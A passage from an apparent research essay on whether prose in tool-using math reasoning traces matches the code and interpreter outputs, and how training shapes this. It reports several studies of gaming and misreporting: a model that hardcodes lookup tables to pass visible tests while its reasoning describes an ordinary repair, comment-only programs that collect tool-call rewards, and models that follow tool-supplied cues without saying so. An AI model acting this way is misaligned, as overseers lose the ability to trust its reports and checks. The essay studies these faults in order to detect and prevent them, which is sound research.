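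For math, Bai and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B by reinforcement learning, with a reward for correct final answers, and then compared its performance with and without the interpreter. They tested it on two years of the AIME and on OlymMATH, a set of olympiad-level problems, and measured how often at least one of k attempts was right. Performance dropped significantly without the interpreter, but they show the drop only as curves.

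The drop shows that the model needs the interpreter to perform well, but it doesn't show that any particular answer came from a particular output. Part of the drop may occur because the model is in an unfamiliar situation, like the model from Cheng and colleagues that invented outputs when it had no tool.

### Failed programs as natural experiments

Sometimes a program fails on its own, leaving the model no result to copy. Bai and colleagues looked at such cases in 960 responses, 16 for each of 60 AIME problems.

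| | Correct responses (345) | Wrong responses (615) |
|---|---|---|
| All programs ran | 60.6% | 36.0% |
| At least one program failed | 39.4% | 64.0% |
| Last program ran | 65.5% | 40.2% |

The paper attributes the 36.0% of wrong responses in which every program ran to faulty logic in the code, which misled the model. This is plausible for some of them, but the model could also have misread a correct output or made a mistake in its prose after the run.

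They also suggest that error messages can help because they force the model to revise its program. In about 17 correct responses, an earlier program failed but the last one ran. But overall, responses without a failed program were right 49% of the time, compared with 26% of those with at least one failure. Hard problems probably cause both more failed programs and more wrong answers, so this gap doesn't prove that failures are harmful. An experiment could settle this by replacing the output of a working program with an error message and comparing the results.

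The last row of the table is more informative about whether the answer depends on the code. In 34.5% of the correct responses, or about 119, the last program failed. The model must have taken those answers from its prose, an earlier program, or something the last program printed before it failed.

### How much of this concerns math traces?

Only one of these studies used math traces with programs that the model wrote and an interpreter ran.

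| Study | What the researchers changed | Material |
|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | The result from a calculator | Arithmetic, with no code written by the model |
| Kraishan | The response to one tool call | Files, travel, trading and similar tasks |
| Somov and colleagues | The reasoning before the answer or tool call | Grading, fact-checking, tables and code tracing |
| Hou and colleagues | The image returned by the tool | Visual search |
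| Tong and colleagues | Whether Python ran the code | Algorithmic tasks, including some arithmetic |
| Bai and colleagues | Whether the model had an interpreter | Competition math |

Bai and colleagues removed the interpreter but didn't alter individual outputs, so their experiment doesn't measure how often a math model would accept an altered one, such as 450 in place of 540.

### Do models acknowledge what came from a tool?

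If an edit shows that a tool's output affected the answer, we can compare this with the reasons the model wrote. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) introduced FACE-Eval, a test that makes a similar comparison for opinions. Each question, such as how to vote on resettling refugees in a county, comes with a cue about the user's political or ethical preferences. The same cue appears either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call.

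When their answers followed the cue, all 15 open models less often stated their decision to tailor the answer if the cue came from a tool, by 8 to 77 percentage points. Every model also followed the cue without saying so more often when it came from a tool, by 3 to 21 points. Instructing the models to name the source of all relevant information narrowed this second gap for seven models and widened it for four.

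Gema and colleagues didn't test math, and a hint about someone's politics is very different from the result of a calculation. There is no obvious reason for a math trace to leave out that a number came from Python, and traces often include this. The opposite fault seems more likely, where an answer the model had already reached in prose is presented as the program's result.

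## What does training on mismatched traces do to a model?

Mismatched training traces could lower a model's accuracy, or they could teach it to write prose that does not describe what its code computes. This habit need not lower the model's scores, because false comments don't change the output of correct code, but they mislead anyone who tries to check the program.

### What the supervised loss rewards

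When developers train a model on a finished trace, the model has to predict each token from everything before it. The loss for a token is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually comes next. Training adjusts the model to make the total loss smaller. For ToRA, Gou and colleagues write this total as

−Σ log P(rᵢ₊₁ aᵢ₊₁ | q, r₁ … oᵢ)

where q is the problem and the sum runs over the steps of the trace. The prose r and the code a stand to the left of the bar, so the model learns to write them. The output o appears only to the right, so the model reads it but doesn't learn to predict it. This is output masking.

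Li, Zou and Liu (2025), in *TORL*, use the same masking in reinforcement learning. They report that it makes training much more stable by keeping the model from memorising particular outputs, but they give no figures for a run without it.

Masking does not teach the model to follow the output. In the trace with cancelling faults, the program prints 467 but the written answer is 401. Suppose a model in training gives 467 a probability of 0.9 as the next number and 401 a probability of 0.05, and each number is a single token. The loss on the answer is −ln 0.05, or about 3.0. If the trace had reported the output accurately, the loss would have been about 0.1. Training therefore pushes the model towards writing 401 after an output of 467. Similarly, if a trace has "up to 1001" in its prose and `range(1, 1001)` in its code, the model gets the lowest loss by repeating the mistake.

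One mismatched trace among thousands has little effect. A model that fitted its training data perfectly would reproduce a mismatch about as often as it occurs in similar contexts. If 5% of traces misreport the output, and nothing in the text predicts which ones, the model would give the misreport a probability of about 5%. Gou and colleagues tested ToRA with greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, so a fault this rare would hardly ever appear.

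But mismatches are probably concentrated in certain kinds of problems. If most traces in which Python prints a long decimal then convert it to a wrong fraction, a wrong fraction becomes the most probable continuation, and greedy decoding will produce one nearly every time. So a model could still learn to make this kind of error on one type of problem, even from a dataset with few mismatches overall.

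### What happens without the prose

If prose had no effect on accuracy, false prose would be unlikely to do much damage. Gou and colleagues tested whether prose affects accuracy by training ToRA models on programs alone. The table gives accuracy on MATH in percent.

| Model size | Full ToRA | Without output space shaping | Without prose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 44.6 | 40.2 | 36.8 |
| 13B | 48.1 | 44.6 | 40.2 |
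| 34B | 50.8 | 47.4 | 41.9 |
| 70B | 49.7 | 47.3 | 41.5 |

Without prose, accuracy is 7.8 to 8.9 points lower than in the full models, which also had the extra traces from output space shaping. If the models without prose did not have those traces, the middle column is the fairer comparison, and the loss is 3.4 to 5.8 points. In a separate test on LLaMA-2, with equal amounts of data and no shaping, interleaved prose and code scored 6.7 points higher than programs alone.

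The loss depends on the topic. The models without prose scored 15 to 19 points lower than the full models on precalculus, but only about 1 to 3 points lower on counting and probability. Gou and colleagues credit the prose with helping the model plan, correct itself and put the answer into its final form. A program can often solve a counting problem by trying every case, so there may be less to plan.

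These figures measure the effect of removing the prose, but a mismatched trace still has prose. Training on mismatched prose could be better than training on none, because a plan with one wrong detail is still mostly right. It could also be worse, because the model learns to rely on a plan that doesn't match the program.

### Training on corrupted reasoning

Two studies from 2025 trained models on deliberately wrong reasoning, though without an interpreter. Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on long solutions written in prose. Accuracy was only 3.2% lower when the solutions had wrong final answers than when they were correct. Changing some digits in the solutions or removing words such as "wait" also did little harm, but shuffling or deleting steps did much more. The researchers conclude that the structure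 of the reasoning matters more than its content.

In *Beyond Semantics*, Stechly, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch to find paths through mazes. Each training example contained a record of a search algorithm's steps, followed by the path. Models trained on records unrelated to the maze did about as well as models trained on correct records, and sometimes better on unfamiliar kinds of maze. Even models trained only on correct records sometimes wrote an invalid record before a correct path.

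When those models solved a new problem, they wrote every intermediate step themselves. In a code trace, the output comes from outside the model and is often more reliable than anything the model could work out alone, so mismatches there may still do harm. Running the code accounted for nearly all of the gain that Tong and colleagues measured, and a model that learned to write its next sentence regardless of the output would lose much of that benefit.

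A false comment doesn't change what a program computes, so a model that has learned to write false comments can still get the right output from the interpreter and report it. I therefore expect mismatches between the output and the prose to reduce accuracy more than false comments do.

The answer filter makes this worse because it keeps overruled outputs only when the final answer was right. Overruling always succeeds in the remaining traces, so a model trained on them could learn to overrule outputs too readily, even though every answer in its training data is correct.

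Removing suspect traces doesn't always help, as OpenMathReasoning's abandoned filters showed. CoRT's 30 edited traces suggest that a small set of consistent examples can establish a habit.

### Reinforcement learning on final answers

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own traces, so it does not have to imitate another model's mismatches. But the usual reward depends only on the final answer. ToRL gives 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. For each problem, the model writes 16 solutions, and the training algorithm, GRPO, compares each reward with the rest of the group:

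A = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose 8 of 16 solutions to the 1001 problem are right. The mean is 0 and the standard deviation is 1, so A is 1 for each right solution and −1 for each wrong one. Training makes the tokens the model wrote in the right solutions more likely and those in the wrong solutions less likely. A solution that uses the short range or `print(401)` gets the same credit as a sound one. The solution that omits the exclusion and answers 467 gets −1 on every token it wrote, including those in the sentence that accurately reports its output.

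Training over many problems would discourage this mistake, even though the reward does not penalize it in this example. The short range gives a wrong count for 40% of upper limits, so a model that always used it would average a reward of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 on such problems, compared with 1 for a model that never did. Training would not discourage a mismatch that never affects the answer, such as a false comment above a correct line.

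Some evidence suggests that an answer reward can improve how a model uses code. During the first 100 training steps of ToRL, the share of responses with code rose from 40% to 80%. A growing share of the code also came before the final answer instead of after it, where it could only confirm a result. In one example, the model solved a problem in prose, found that its program gave a different result, and corrected its answer. But ToRL-7B was among the models that Xu and colleagues found ignoring correct outputs, so training on final answers had not eliminated that fault.

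### When the reward counts tool calls

If the final answer reveals too little about the code, the reward can also depend on the code itself. Li and colleagues tried this in a variant of ToRL, subtracting 0.5 from the reward if a response contained code that could not run, but accuracy did not improve. They suspect that the penalty pushed the model towards overly simple programs, which are the least likely to fail.

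Rewarding successful tool calls can lead a model to make calls that do nothing. In *CodeDance*, Song, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a model to answer questions about images by writing Python. When the reward gave credit for every successful tool call, the model answered one counting question correctly without code, then added a program containing only a comment, which said that the task needed no code because the answer was visible in the image. The program had nothing to execute, so it finished without an error, and the training log recorded a tool success rate of 1.0.

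The comment accurately described the code, so the two matched. The problem was the reward, which counted an empty program as useful work. In a math trace, the same incentive would favour `print(401)` after the model had already found the answer.

Song and colleagues compared several rewards on seven image benchmarks. With a reward for the right answer and format, average accuracy was 66.8%, with 1.42 turns per question. Adding the bonus for successful calls increased the number of turns to 2.26 and lowered accuracy to 65.6%. Their own reward reached 68.1%. It includes a bonus for successful calls that shrinks as a question gets easier:

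bonus = w × d × (successful calls / all calls), with d = 1 / (1 + e^(−4(0.5 − μ))) − 0.2

Here μ is the share of the model's attempts at the question that were right, and w is 1 for a right answer and 0.5 for a wrong one. If a quarter of the attempts are right, d is 0.53. If more than about 85% are right, d is negative, so the bonus becomes a penalty, which discourages needless calls on easy questions.

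But the formula still defines success as running without an error. On a hard question, a program containing only comments would earn the full bonus if the answer were right and half if it were wrong. To close this gap, the reward would have to depend on what the program computes.

### Can training make prose and computation agree?

Ananthula and Kumarappan (2026), in *Decodable but Not Faithful*, come close to testing mismatched code explanations directly. They trained GPT-2, a small model released in 2019, on short programs, each followed by an explanation and tags for properties such as how fast the program runs. They deliberately used explanations that did not match the code.

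The trained model usually got the tags right and the explanation wrong. For selection sort, which repeatedly looks for the smallest remaining item, it correctly tagged the running time as growing with the square of the list's length. But in its explanation, it wrote that the code "Computes the sum of a list with a single pass" and gave a running time proportional to the length. It also explained a Caesar cipher as a search for palindromes. In the examples the researchers reviewed, the explanations gave the right running time about 18% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing among the three options.

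In this test, the model learned to write false explanations, but about 98% of its tags were right. There was no comparison with a model trained on matching explanations, which might have done even better on the tags. The programs also came from only 19 templates, so the model could have memorised the tags for each. Nobody ran the programs during the task, so the model had no output to ignore.

Unsurprisingly, training on false explanations led the model to write false explanations. An extra training objective did not correct them. Ananthula and Kumarappan added a small classifier to predict the correct tags from the model's internal activations as it processed the explanation, then trained the model to make those predictions accurate. The classifier's accuracy across 12 properties rose from 28.6% to 98.6%, but the explanations did not improve, even when they gave the objective up to 10,000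 times more weight.

The researchers point out that the objective applies to the activations, not the words. The model can see the program while it writes the explanation, so its activations can carry the correct running time even when the explanation describes a different algorithm. Once the classifier succeeds, the objective has no further effect, whatever its weight.

In another test, they trained two classifiers to predict whether Lean would accept a short proof, one from the prose and the other from the proof itself. They then paired correct proofs with prose that called them faulty, and faulty proofs with prose that called them correct. The prose classifier nearly always agreed with the prose, while the proof classifier nearly always judged the proof correctly. Neither classifier detects a mismatch alone, but they would disagree on mismatched pairs, so comparing their predictions might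 be a way to find mismatches.

### Hidden shortcuts in ordinary reinforcement learning

A model can also learn to leave its real method out of its reasoning without training on mismatched examples. In *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, Jia, Benton and Easley (2026) asked Gemma 3 models with 4 and 12 billion parameters to repair faulty programs. The prompt included several tests with their expected results, and the reward depended on passing them. The models soon passed nearly all the visible tests, but the 4-billion-parameter model passed only about 32% of the hidden ones. It had often written a lookup table that returned the expected results for the inputs in the visible tests.

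After ordinary reinforcement learning, the model's reasoning almost never mentioned the lookup table in its code. In one example, the prompt prohibited hardcoding the test inputs. The model listed missing edge cases, proposed comparing parts of a grid, and then submitted a lookup table. Its written reasoning did not match its code, and the reward did not discourage this mismatch.

Jia and colleagues tried four changes to the training update. All left the reward and the sampled solutions as they were:

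- **Update mask:** while computing the update, they stop the answer from attending to the prompt. The model can then see the test cases in the prompt only while it writes its reasoning.
- **Gradient mask:** the answer can still attend to the prompt, but training doesn't directly strengthen that connection.
- **CoT gradient:** only the positions in the reasoning contribute directly to changes in the model's weights.
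- **FACT:** they disturb the model's internal representation of the prompt, so that relying directly on the prompt becomes less dependable.

With the gradient mask, the model's reasoning still omitted the lookup table. The other three methods made the table appear there much more often, and CoT gradient did so most consistently. None of them stopped the model from using lookup tables.

The improvement is also narrower than "more faithful" suggests. The main measure counted a shortcut as visible if the reasoning contained the lookup code. In the published examples from the three successful methods, the prose still describes an ordinary repair and introduces "a corrected version", but the code that follows is the lookup table. A reader can now find the shortcut by reading the code in the reasoning, but the sentences around it are as misleading as before. Jia and colleagues also used an LLM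 judge, which ranked the methods similarly, but it too could have given credit for the code alone.

Their math experiments cover reasoning in prose. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on competition problems without hints and tested it with wrong hints in the prompt. Ordinary training and CoT gradient led to similar accuracy without hints, and the models followed wrong hints about equally often. But with ordinary training, the model became less likely to mention the hints it followed as training went on. With CoT gradient, its reasoning mentioned the hint in about 90% of the cases where it followed one.

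These methods would need changes for tool-using traces. They encourage the answer to depend on the reasoning as a whole, which in these traces includes both the model's own calculation and the interpreter's output. A model that based its answer on its own calculation instead of the output would still satisfy them. Making the answer depend only on the output would fix this, but it would also train the model to accept the output of a faulty program.

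Another approach is to reward agreement between the written reasoning and the code, but a model could earn that reward with vague statements like "We now compute the answer," which fit any program. To prevent this, a second model could write its own program from the first model's plan, and the first model would be rewarded only if both programs gave the same outputs on several new inputs. A vague plan would fail because the second model could not tell what to compute. The preference training used against Tool-Induced Myopia also acts directly on the written text, though it targeted overstated results rather than false descriptions of code.

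### A direct test

None of the experiments above varies the share of mismatched code traces while keeping everything else the same. Such an experiment could start with several thousand traces that have passed both an answer filter and a careful consistency check. For each trace, the researchers would prepare these alternatives, all with the same problem and the same correct final answer:

| Version | What changes | Example from the 1001 problem |
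|---|---|---|
| False plan | The prose before the program | The plan counts numbers divisible by 3 or 7, but the program is correct |
| Ignored output | The program and its output | The program prints 467, and the model answers 401 |
| Redundant code | The program | The prose finds 401, and the program is `print(401)` |
| Paraphrase | Only the wording of the prose | The plan is the same in other words |

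The paraphrased version is a control, because rewriting can affect training even when the meaning stays the same. The ignored-output version breaks both links, which is hard to avoid because a trace that reaches the right answer without using the output usually needs a faulty program.

The researchers would then train copies of one model with 0%, 5%, 20%, 50% and 100% of the traces replaced by one of these versions. They could add a model trained without prose, as in the ToRA experiment, to see whether a false plan is better or worse than no plan. All the models would solve the same new problems with a working interpreter.

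Accuracy is the easiest result to measure, but detecting small differences requires a large test. With 1,000 problems and accuracy near 50%, the margin of error for the difference between two models is about 4.4 percentage points if we treat their results as independent, so a loss of 3 points could go unnoticed. It would help to use several training runs per condition and several attempts per problem, and to compare the models problem by problem.

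To measure the learned habit, the researchers would need to check the new traces for mismatches by rerunning the code with other numbers and comparing the prose with the output. They should also replace some correct outputs with wrong ones and some wrong outputs with correct ones. A model trained on traces in which outputs were ignored might give the same answer despite both kinds of change, which would mean it had become less responsive to its tool rather than better at spotting errors.

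The experiment should also vary where the mismatches occur. One condition could spread the 5% at random, and another could put them all in problems with decimal outputs. If clustering matters as much as the supervised loss suggests, the second model would misreport decimals far more often than the first, despite training on the same number of faulty traces. Finally, giving each model the same reinforcement learning on final answers would show which habits that training removes. False plans above correct programs seem the most likely to survive, because they don't lower the model's reward.
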